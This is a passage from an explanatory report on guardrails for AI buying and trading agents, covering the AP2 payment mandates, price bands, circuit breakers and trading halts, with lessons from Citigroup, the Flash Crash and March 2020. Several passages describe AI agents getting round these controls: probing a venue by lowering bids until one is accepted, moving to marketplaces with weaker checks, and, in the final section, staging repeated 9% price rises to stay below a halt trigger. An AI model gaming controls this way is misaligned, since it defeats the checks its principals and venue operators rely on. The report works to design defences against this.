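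The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a sister company €12,975,000 (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). That company had outsourced its monitoring to London but was still responsible for its own controls (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades*, 2024). A principal that rents an agent together with its guardrails should expect to be similarly responsible, at least for its own losses.

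Soft warnings would be even weaker if an AI agent could dismiss them. They should go to a person and be few enough for that person to read. A hard block should stop serious errors.

### Payment mandates for AI agents

Payment systems for AI agents are starting to use the same logic. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The protocol authorizes payments, and other systems, such as card networks, move the money.

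AP2 has one mode for users who approve each purchase, as they do in ChatGPT Wallet, and another for users who are absent. Absent users sign two "open mandates" in advance. One limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the other limits what it may pay. The agent then finds a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate with the exact details. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credentials each compare the closed mandate with the open one and must refuse the purchase if the two don't match.

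AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists fields that correspond to most of the checks above:

| Broker's check | AP2 version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Limit price | No limit per unit; a range for the whole payment |
| Quantity | An exact quantity for each listed item |
| Expiry | An optional expiry time |
| Maximum order value | The top of the payment range |
| Cumulative exposure | A total budget for repeated payments under one mandate |
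| Repeated execution | A frequency, such as monthly, and a maximum number of payments |
| Approved counterparties | Lists of allowed merchants and payees |

For the buying agent, the mandates might allow 200 units of one product, from any of three suppliers, for no more than $2,400 in total. Since the quantity is fixed, this limits the price to $12 a unit. If the order included several products, the agent could overpay for one and stay within the total. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, and a maximum price for each item would be useful.

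The expiry time should always be filled in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. AP2 also records amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so $279.99 becomes 27999. Software that confuses cents with dollars will repeat Citigroup's mistake on a smaller scale, with amounts wrong by a factor of 100.

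All the verification must run in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software with fixed rules instead of an AI model, so an agent can't persuade it to waive a spending limit. But AP2 has no rule as strict as the US requirement that the broker alone control the checks. The company that provides the agent may also run the approval screen and supply the payment credentials.

Duplicate purchases are another weak point. An agent must not present a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases under one mandate, but the agent has to enforce it on itself, and the agent may be faulty. The rule becomes a guardrail only if the payment provider also records used mandates and refuses to accept them again.

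The agent also drafts the limits that the user signs. If it has misunderstood the request, the user has a chance to notice on the approval screen but may still miss the mistake. The Citigroup trader clicked OK on a screen that showed $196 billion.

### What still gets through

An order for the wrong item at a fair price passes every check on price, quantity, total and timing. AP2's list of acceptable items would catch the mistake if the principal knew the right product code in advance. Translations and advertising campaigns have no such code, and a principal who could specify exactly what to buy would already have done much of the agent's work.

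Small orders can also add up to a large loss without breaking a limit. An agent that wastes $150 a day stays far below its $3,000 daily cap but loses $54,750 in a year. Caps over longer periods help. If the principal needs 200 units a month and they cost $2,000, a monthly cap of $3,000 limits the waste to $1,000 once the agent has bought them.

Other mistakes pass because the limits are too wide. After its 2022 loss, Citigroup's London desk added a hard block for baskets worth more than $4 billion. This would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but not a $58 million sale entered at 60 times its proper size, or about $3.5 billion. A separate limit on single-stock orders, which Citigroup cut from $2 billion to $250 million, might catch that error if one of the orders were large enough. A trading desk may need that much room for its largest legitimate orders. A principal with more regular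 needs can test a proposed limit against past purchases to see how many it would have blocked, and send the rare large order to a person for approval. A temporarily loosened limit should expire automatically, or it may stay in place for years, as Citigroup's 15% setting did.

Agents can each stay within their limits while no one tracks their combined total. If ten departments in a company each run a buying agent with a $3,000 daily cap, the company could lose $30,000 a day. A shared running total would fix this, but an AP2 budget covers only the payments made under one mandate. Even a US broker, which must add up each customer's orders, sees only those that come through its own systems.

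Nobody keeps a running total for agents that belong to different principals. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with 400 agents whose decisions matched those of three AI models, all smaller than today's best. After one fake headline, every agent sold all its shares at about the same time, and the market crashed in every run. Each sale would have looked legitimate in a check of only that agent's orders. Automatic freezes and hard loss limits, both applied outside the model, prevented the crash. Checks on individual agents may therefore limit the damage from a shared mistake, but only if enough principals install them.

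These checks also do not help when valid orders for a good exceed its supply. Aldridge notes that none of the agent protocols for payment, identity or tools determines who gets a scarce resource.

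## Setting price bands

A price band covers every order at a venue, so it can restrain even agents whose principals set no price limit or a careless one. A limit on one agent's orders protects only the principal who set it. The venue operator has to choose the reference price, the width of the band, how often the band moves and what happens to an order outside it.

### The reference price

The reference price matters most, because an error in it can make the venue reject sensible orders. Suppose a part is worth $10 and the band is 5% either way. With the right reference price, agents can pay between $9.50 and $10.50. If the venue mistakenly uses $13, the band runs from $12.35 to $13.65. Agents can then overpay by as much as $3.65, and the venue rejects orders at the correct price.

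LULD, the US rule for single stocks, once had a weakness of this kind. The SEC staff paper *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) explains that when a stock had no opening trade, the first reference price was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far apart early in the day. A bid of $60 and an offer of $100 would give a reference price of $80, even for a stock that had closed at $98 the day before. Since 2016, the rule has used the previous closing price instead.

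Closing prices can go stale, however, because companies often release news after the market closes. US exchanges were due to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore bases the overnight bands on both the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. For most stocks, the lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. A stock that closed at $100 and last sold for $90 as of 7:45 p.m. could trade overnight between $72 and $120.

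An average of recent trades stays more current, but faulty agents can move it. If a stock has traded 100 times at $100 in the past five minutes, one more trade at $95 lowers the simple average by about 5 cents. If it has traded only three times, the same trade lowers the average by $1.25. The median, or middle price, would stay at $100 in both cases, but it would also be wrong if most buyers shared the same error.

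### The width

A narrow band catches smaller errors but blocks more legitimate orders. Suppose legitimate prices for a $10 part follow a bell curve around the reference price, with a standard deviation of 4%. A band of 5% either way would block about 21% of legitimate orders, while a band of 12% would block about 0.3%. The wider band would let an agent overpay by up to $1.20 per part instead of 50 cents. Real prices usually include more extreme values than a bell curve, so a designer should test a proposed width on past purchases.

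LULD uses wider bands for stocks that are cheaper or trade less. Tier 1 contains the largest companies and the more heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 contains most other stocks and funds. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these widths:

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

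The widths double for all Tier 1 stocks and the cheaper Tier 2 stocks in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, when prices tend to move more.

Tier 2 still has most of the pauses, despite its wider bands. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more made up 41% of the securities in 2025 but about 65% of the pauses. A market for AI agents would probably need different band widths for different goods too, since a band that suits printer paper might halt trade in something whose price changes hourly.

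A tight band doesn't necessarily calm a market. Taiwan's stock exchange limited daily price moves to 3%, 5% or 7% at different times between 1985 and 1990, and the tighter limits did not significantly reduce volatility. Tighter limits may also strengthen the magnet effect, since the price is never far from a limit.

### How often the band moves

A band can stay fixed for a whole session, as the overnight bands do, or follow the market, as LULD's daytime bands do. For example, if a Tier 1 stock has traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, its band runs from $95 to $105.

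The system keeps recalculating the five-minute average. It changes the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1% and it has been in place for at least 30 seconds. An average of $100.80 would leave it unchanged. In a simulation by Moise and Flaherty, the average reaches $101.10 and becomes the new reference price. At a width of 5%, the band would move to roughly $96 to $106.

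Suppose the price falls while the band is still $95 to $105. When the lowest offer reaches $95, the stock enters a limit state. Nobody can trade below $95, and the reference price freezes. If buyers take or sellers withdraw all the shares offered at $95 within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading on all markets for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction. The same happens in reverse if the highest bid reaches $105.

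The 15 seconds give the market a chance to recover from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers. The previous rule, which US markets introduced in 2010, paused a stock immediately after trades moved its price by 10% within five minutes, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in that stock. LULD responds to quotes instead and is designed to block the mistaken trade.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, saw no need to adjust the bands. The counts suggest most disruptions were short, but they don't measure how much harm the bands prevented.

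A slow fall can avoid the band altogether because it drags the reference price down with it. Suppose the $100 stock loses 1% of its price every minute and trades at a steady rate. The table assumes that the fall has been going on for at least five minutes by the second row, and it ignores the 1% threshold for changing the reference price:

| Minutes since the fall began | Current price | Five-minute average | Lower limit |
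|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 10 | $90.44 | $92.75 | $88.11 |
| 30 | $73.97 | $75.86 | $72.07 |
| 60 | $54.72 | $56.11 | $53.31 |

The stock loses 45% of its value in an hour without a trading pause. The 1% threshold can leave the lower limit about 1% higher than in the table, but still below the current price. The stock would have to fall steadily by about 1.7% a minute to trigger a limit state.

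A fixed band would stop this fall. If the venue also refused trades more than 20% below the opening price of $100, the stock would hit that limit after about 22 minutes. The fixed band would also block a justified fall, so someone would need the authority to reset it. A market for AI agents could use a moving band to catch sudden errors and a wider fixed band to catch drift.

Bands can also miss crashes that AI agents cause. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a fake headline did not trigger the LULD pause in any of 300 runs.

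### Orders outside the band

The simplest response to an order outside the band is to refuse it. LULD marks quotes outside the band as unexecutable, and the overnight rules require venues to have procedures to keep such prices off the screen as well. But an AI agent might respond to a refusal by lowering its bid a little at a time until the venue accepts it, and would then pay the highest price allowed. The venue could prevent this by blocking an agent after, say, three refusals.

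Repricing changes the order to the nearest price within the band. If an agent bids $130 for the $100 stock, the venue lowers the bid to $105. That helps a trader who wants the shares but has misjudged a fast market. However, a bid that is 30% too high may mean the agent has confused two products or two currencies. Repricing would then complete the wrong purchase and remove the clearest sign of the mistake.

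Human review suits large, infrequent purchases that can wait. It fails when there are too many alerts to read, as at Citigroup in 2022.

A venue can also let a trade go through and cancel it later. During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels at 2:40 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel them all as "clearly erroneous". If a stock had been at $100 at 2:40 p.m., a purchase at $39 was cancelled but one at $41 stood. Nobody could have known the cutoff while trading. A trader who had bought at $39 and resold at $90 might also have had to deliver shares they no longer had.

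Exchanges have since published thresholds in advance. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (Federal Register, 2015) gave the guideline for normal trading hours as 10% for securities up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. These thresholds overlapped with LULD. If a stock had last traded at $100, a trade at $96 was inside LULD's 5% band but far enough from the last price for an exchange to consider canceling it. The SEC (2016) called for the two sets of rules to fit together, so that trades inside the bands would stand unless there had been a genuine technical failure.

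Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction in canceled trades under LULD's price bands compared with the earlier pause rule. Their data did not separate clearly erroneous trades from other cancellations, so this is only weak evidence about whether the bands reduce errors.

An exchange can cancel a share trade because it can return both the shares and the money. An advertiser can't give back an advertisement that people have seen, and a translator can't recover hours already worked. Agent markets in services therefore need to block bad orders before they go through.

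### August 24, 2015

LULD had its hardest test on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints key figures from the SEC staff's analysis. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index opened 5.2% below its previous close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. but had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. Many other exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's, were much less stable. In the opening minutes, the quantity of buy and sell orders for these products near the best prices was more than 90% below normal.

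The SEC counted 1,278 LULD pauses on August 24, 2015, compared with 37 on the median day in 2025. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the 1,278 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in exchange-traded funds to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of the orders that others could trade against.

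Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The bands were symmetrical, so they held back recoveries as well as falls.

The rules for reopening auctions could make this worse. NYSE Arca, an exchange that listed many of the affected funds, allowed a security priced above $50 to reopen no more than 1% from its last sale. Suppose a fund was worth $95 but had last traded at $70. It could reopen at no more than $70.70, and buyers could then push it up 5% to $74.24 before it paused again. Even rising as far as the rules allowed each time, it would need five pauses after reopening at $70.70, or 25 minutes, to get back to $95. With the doubled bands that applied until 9:45 that morning, it would need two.

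The SEC found that reopening prices on NYSE Arca were much less scattered than on other exchanges, but that the auctions "left many unexecuted order imbalances" (quoted in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*). Prices looked orderly partly because many people could not trade. NYSE Arca concluded that its limits were too narrow and proposed temporarily widening them to between 3% and 10%.

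Nasdaq later proposed using the limit that had triggered the pause as the auction's reference price, according to the SEC (2017). If a stock paused at a lower limit of $95, the reference price would be $95.

The S&P 500 index also relied on stale reference prices that morning. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its stocks in the index, and the index used the previous Friday's closing prices for the rest. It therefore never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, while the fund that tracked it was down 7.8%. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 7% fall in the index, so it did not trigger.

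### Whether limits only delay the price

Critics argue that price limits delay price changes without preventing them. Suppose bad news cuts the value of a stock from 1,000 yen to 700, but the price may fall only 200 yen in a day. The price falls to 800 yen on Monday and to 700 on Tuesday, so the market has two days of losses instead of one, and anyone who bought at 800 yen has overpaid.

Kim and Rhee (1997), in *Price Limit Performance*, looked for this pattern in Tokyo Stock Exchange data from 1989 to 1992. They compared stocks that hit their daily limit with stocks that moved at least 90% of the way to the limit without reaching it. If limits had no side effects, the two groups should have behaved similarly afterwards.

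Stocks that hit the limit stayed volatile for longer than the comparison group, and their prices more often kept moving in the same direction the next day. Trading in them also rose the next day, while trading in the comparison group fell, which suggests that the limit had kept people from trading when they wanted to. Kim and Rhee concluded that price limits may be ineffective.

One weakness of the comparison is that a stock that hits its limit may have had bigger news than one that just misses it, so it might have been more volatile the next day even without a limit. A later study of the same exchange, which used intraday as well as daily prices, reached a more favorable conclusion about the limits.

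The harm from a delay also depends on its length. Tokyo's limits could hold a price back until the next day, while LULD pauses normally last five minutes. If an AI agent has misplaced a decimal point, the real value hasn't changed, and a delay gives people time to correct the mistake. But if the price of copper has really jumped, a band that stays fixed all day will keep honest buyers from getting any.

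### When the ceiling becomes the price

A published ceiling can also raise prices by giving sellers an obvious figure to settle on, which economists call a focal point. Sellers can coordinate without communicating, because each can see the ceiling and expect the others to charge it.

Knittel and Stango (2003) tested this in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, using US credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. Well over half the card issuers in their sample that faced a cap charged exactly the maximum. That alone does not prove collusion, because every issuer would also charge 18% under an 18% cap if competition would otherwise have led to a rate of 20%. But if competition would have led to 15%, issuers that all charged 18% would be using the cap as a target.

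Their statistical model separated these two cases and showed that tacit collusion at the cap was common in the early 1980s but faded by the end of the decade, as the market became more national. An earlier version of the study, *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, found that collusion was less likely where the cap was higher and more likely where a few issuers dominated the market.

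Other evidence on whether price ceilings encourage collusion is mixed. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a study of gasoline in eight eastern Canadian cities from 1999 to 2007. Price ceilings were associated with higher prices, but the researchers could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. *Collusion through price ceilings* reports a laboratory experiment designed to make the effect as likely as possible, yet collusion was no more common with a ceiling than without one.

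The risk is probably greatest where a few sellers deal with the same buyers repeatedly and everyone knows the ceiling. The agent from earlier sections buys 200 parts worth $10 each and may pay up to $12 for each part. If suppliers learn its limit and all quote $12, the guardrail costs the principal an extra $400 on every order, which could soon exceed the cost of an occasional mistake. A principal should therefore keep its limit secret from sellers. A venue usually has to publish its band, so it should set the ceiling well above the usual price and check whether quotes start to cluster there.

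### Reference prices for unique goods

There are no previous trades of the same custom logo or translation to average. The principal or the platform has to use past quotes, an estimate of the cost or other sellers' bids instead, and any of these can be misleading.

Past quotes may be for a different kind of job. Suppose a firm paid about $1,000 for each of its last three translated manuals. The next manual is the same length but contains legal text that needs a specialist, and specialists charge $1,800. A band of 20% around $1,000 would exclude all of them. Quotes also go out of date, and those that buyers rejected may have been too high. If the same agent accepted all the earlier quotes and tends to overpay, the reference price will be too high as well.

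A cost estimate can be fitted to the job. At $40 an hour, a translation expected to take 30 hours would cost $1,200. But if it takes 45 hours, the fair price is $1,800, and the estimate has the same problem as the old quotes. The seller may inflate its estimate, but the buying agent's estimate is a worse check, because if the agent has misread the brief, the same mistake will affect both its offer and the band meant to catch it.

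Peer bids, which are other sellers' bids for the same job, are current and respond to the same brief, but there may be only a few. Suppose three translators' agents bid $1,000, $1,100 and, because of an extra zero, $10,000. The average is $4,033, so a band of 50% either side would run from about $2,017 to $6,050 and exclude all three bids. The median is $1,100, so the same band would run from $550 to $1,650 and exclude only the mistaken bid. The median fails if two of the three agents make the same mistake or if the bidders have agreed on a price.

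Basing a price band on two reference prices is safer than using one, provided they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose past quotes suggest $1,000 and the median bid is $1,400. The method for overnight share trading would add 20% to the higher figure and allow anything up to $1,680, which lets trading continue when one reference is out of date. A cautious principal could instead add 20% to the lower figure and send any bid above $1,200 to a person.

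## Halting trading and restarting it

Buying agents that share a mistake can keep buying at the top of a price band until their budgets or the suppliers' stocks run out. A halt stops them and everyone else. Its designer has to choose what triggers it, whom it covers, how long it lasts and how trading restarts.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the rules for market-wide halts in US stock trading. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, trading stops for 15 minutes on all US exchanges that trade shares or share options, then restarts with an auction in each stock. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

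### What a pause is for

US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in one day. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* quotes their stated aim, which was to give people more information and more opportunity to assess it.

Suppose the going price of a $10 part jumps to $16 in two minutes. If trading is paused, a purchasing manager can phone a supplier to find out whether there is a real shortage. Sellers who weren't watching have time to offer more parts. And if agents have been raising their bids in response to each other's, the pause stops them because there are no new prices to respond to.

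The pause also hurts people with good reasons to trade. A factory that will shut down tomorrow without the part can't buy it at any price, and an investor who needs cash can't sell. Anyone who relies on the market's price, including another venue that uses it to set a price band, has to work with an old one.

Trade can also move elsewhere. In March 2020, futures on the S&P 500 hit their overnight price limit several times. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, an analysis by the trading firm Optiver, shows that the value of trading in S&P 500 products halved during these episodes. The share of that trading in the largest fund tracking the index rose from its usual 4% to 20%. An AI agent that finds one marketplace closed may likewise try another with weaker checks.

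### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known successful trading halt lasted five seconds, during the Flash Crash of 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of a joint report that reconstructs the crash, written by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual trading and software that took account of price and time.

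The 9% rule created a feedback loop. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose software trades rapidly and rarely builds up a large position, buy the 900 and resell them to one another. If this raises the total to 30,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 2,700 a minute, even though nobody has bought the contracts to hold them.

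Something like this happened at 2:45 p.m., when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buy orders near the market price had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds, bringing its total fall since 2:41 to more than 5%.

The crash did not require the fast traders' software to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. High-frequency traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as before it. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

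At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that its system pauses trading when a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, would push the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, that range was 6 index points, or a little under 0.6% at the time. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place until an auction set a new price.

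When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and then began to rise. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders a chance to supply the missing orders. The timing supports this, though buyers might have returned anyway after such a steep fall. The pause did not stop the original seller, whose program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose.

Five seconds were enough because programs could replace their orders in that time and there was no major news to assess. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. The right length depends on who has to do the checking, and a purchasing manager who needs to reach a supplier may take half a day.

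Individual stocks fared much worse, partly because many firms that normally post buy and sell orders had set their own software to pause after a sharp price move. Staff then had to check whether the data was wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges might cancel its trades. Some firms returned with fewer orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids as low as a penny, which firms had posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price.

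Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they removed many of the buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. The futures pause held back both buyers and sellers, then matched their orders at a single price. If most AI agents have similar automatic stops, a marketplace could lose many of its buyers or sellers in the same way. It should consider halting all trading when an unusually large number of agents have dropped out.

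### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes. A 7% move closed the market for the day.

The index fell through both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening, a period that included the 15-minute halt. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker from the next day.

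The thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors knew that a further drop of that size would lock them in until the next day, which gave them a reason to sell at once. Something similar happened in the US on October 27, 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow, or 4.5%, stopped trading for 30 minutes. After the restart, prices fell quickly past the next trigger, at 550 points, which ended the day's trading. The current US thresholds of 7% and 13% are much further apart.

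*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and failed to stabilize the market. The circuit breaker may also have interacted badly with the daily price limits on individual Chinese stocks. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their upper limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull toward a stock's own limit was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold.

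But the market was already falling and might have fallen just as far without the rule. Another study found no evidence that the index was more likely to reach 7% once it had reached 5%.

### Why a trigger can attract the price

In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model of the magnet effect in which traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, even though this costs them more.

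Suppose an investor wants to sell half of a holding now and half in an hour. Selling everything now would push the price down and cost an extra $500. If a halt comes before the second sale, though, the investor expects to lose $5,000 on the unsold half. With π for the probability of a halt, L for the loss from being stuck and C for the extra cost of hurrying, the investor should

sell early if π × L > C

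Here that means selling early once the chance of a halt exceeds 10%. The early sale pushes the price closer to the trigger, which raises π for everyone else. An investor who would have waited until the chance reached 12% may now sell too. Buying agents could similarly rush to buy and push the price up if they feared that a halt would leave them without a part.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain the magnet effect differently. An investor may be happy to hold 100 shares when they can be sold at any moment, but only 60 through a closure. As a halt approaches, many investors therefore want to sell, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers. This makes prices more volatile as the market nears the trigger.

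Larger swings make the halt itself more likely. If price changes are random, the chance of touching a trigger at distance d within time t is

2 × (1 − Φ(d / (σ√t)))

where σ is the volatility and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Suppose an index is one percentage point above its trigger, and its moves have a standard deviation of 0.1 points a minute. It has about a 20% chance of reaching the trigger within an hour. If fear of the halt doubles the volatility, the chance rises to about 52%. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, describe this effect as the circuit breaker's own presence raising the likelihood that it triggers.

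The researchers also tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading both rose as the market approached the threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. This fits the model, but a falling market is usually volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed. In Chen and colleagues' model, circuit breakers can help or harm investors overall.

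### The US halts of March 2020

The current US circuit breaker triggered for the first time in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. It did so four times in ten days:

| Date | Time of the 7% fall | Change in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

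The index never reached the 13% trigger. The MWCB Working Group found that second-by-second volatility in quotes subsided quickly after each restart, and it recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute halts. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with trading firms as advisers, so it was largely judging its members' own system.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, also reported that selling pressure eased after the halts. It found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to get out before a halt. Instead, they tended to hold back from aggressive trading just beforehand. Less favorably, firms were more reluctant to post orders after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock.

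*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen furthest, and the study concludes that the halts helped on balance. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, a possible sign of a magnet effect.

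These findings are hard to reconcile partly because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little trading to study before them. The market approached the threshold gradually during the day only on March 18. Four halts in one crisis are weak evidence for or against a magnet effect, particularly in markets with different traders.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts, either. Hui Chen, who co-developed the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and that the market would probably have coped. Chen recommends setting the threshold in proportion to normal volatility. The S&P 500 moved an average of 0.7% a day in the first three weeks of February 2020, so a 7% trigger was ten times the average move. In the week before the first halt, the average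 was 3.3%, so the same trigger was only about twice that.

The halts also exposed poor coordination between markets. Stock exchanges stopped trading automatically, but CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. AI agents could do far more in a minute, so any halt that covers several marketplaces needs an automatic signal between them.

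### Stopping one agent or the whole market

A kill switch suits a fault that the operator can trace to one agent, such as a burst of duplicate orders. A general halt is less suitable because it doesn't repair the agent. If the exchanges had paused all trading for five minutes during Knight Capital's 2012 failure, Knight's faulty server would probably have resumed sending bad orders when the market reopened.

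A general halt makes more sense than a kill switch when the trouble involves many principals or nobody knows the cause. During the Flash Crash, the mutual fund's program accounted for less than half of what long-term investors sold between 2:32 and 2:45. To use a kill switch, the exchange would have had to decide within minutes that a customer's legitimate sale was to blame, a judgment the five-second pause didn't require.

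A false alarm also costs far more when it halts the whole market than when it suspends one agent. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents, and each makes purchases that bring its principal an average net gain of $200 an hour. Suspending one agent for 15 minutes puts $50 of gains at risk, while halting them all puts $50,000 at risk. If nine-tenths of the purchases can wait, the general halt still loses $5,000. If none can wait, it loses the full $50,000. A power market has to keep electricity flowing even while its operator suspends trading.

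A marketplace could also suspend every agent that runs on a particular model, if it knows which model each agent uses. This would be a more precise response to a correlated error than a general halt. But if those agents make up most of the buyers, the suspension will affect sellers in much the same way.

The operator can start with the narrowest measure that fits the symptoms. It might automatically suspend an agent that repeats orders, but halt trading in a product only if the price jumps or most offers disappear. After a general halt, it should not reinstate an agent it has identified as faulty until the agent's principal confirms a repair.

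### Reopening with an auction

When a halt ends, the order book may be nearly empty. Suppose a stock normally trades near $20, but heavy selling has pushed the price to $14 and only a few bids remain. If continuous trading simply resumed, the first order to sell at any price might trade at $14 or less and set off another fall.

A reopening auction collects orders during the pause and looks for the price at which the most shares can trade. The orders in this example might add up as follows:

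| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |
| $18 | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| $19 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |

The stock reopens at $18, where 700 shares trade. Even someone who offered to sell at any price receives $18. The auction can still go wrong if few buyers have returned, or if the exchange limits the reopening price too tightly, as NYSE Arca did in August 2015.

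In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Large stocks that had not opened before the halt then had more limit up-limit down (LULD) pauses than those that had, mostly as prices rose. They probably had more pauses because there were fewer recent trades to guide their auctions. CME has since arranged to restart its stock index futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a current price to refer to. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly reopen its busiest standard products first.

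The operator also has to decide what happens to orders placed before the halt. Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, had a setting for whether a halt canceled a member's open orders. For AI agents, canceling is the safer default, since a faulty agent's old orders would otherwise go straight into the auction.

Agents must also be able to recognize a halt, or they may keep resending their orders and fill the auction with duplicates. The operator should send a clear message that software can read, and test it. According to the SEC, a proposal that the NYSE revised in 2022 requires members that take part in circuit breaker tests to report any failure to process the messages. It also requires the exchanges to analyze every real halt and report to the SEC.

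### Agents that learn where the trigger is

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents may learn to trade just below a circuit breaker's trigger or to exploit predictable price moves after a halt. The paper raises this as a problem for future research and doesn't report any cases.

An agent could avoid a halt by keeping each price rise below the trigger. Suppose a marketplace halts trading in a product when its price rises 10% within five minutes. A selling agent with enough influence over the price could raise it by 9%, wait until the five minutes have passed and do it again. After four rounds the price would be 41% higher, without triggering a halt. A second trigger, such as a 15% rise within an hour, would catch this.

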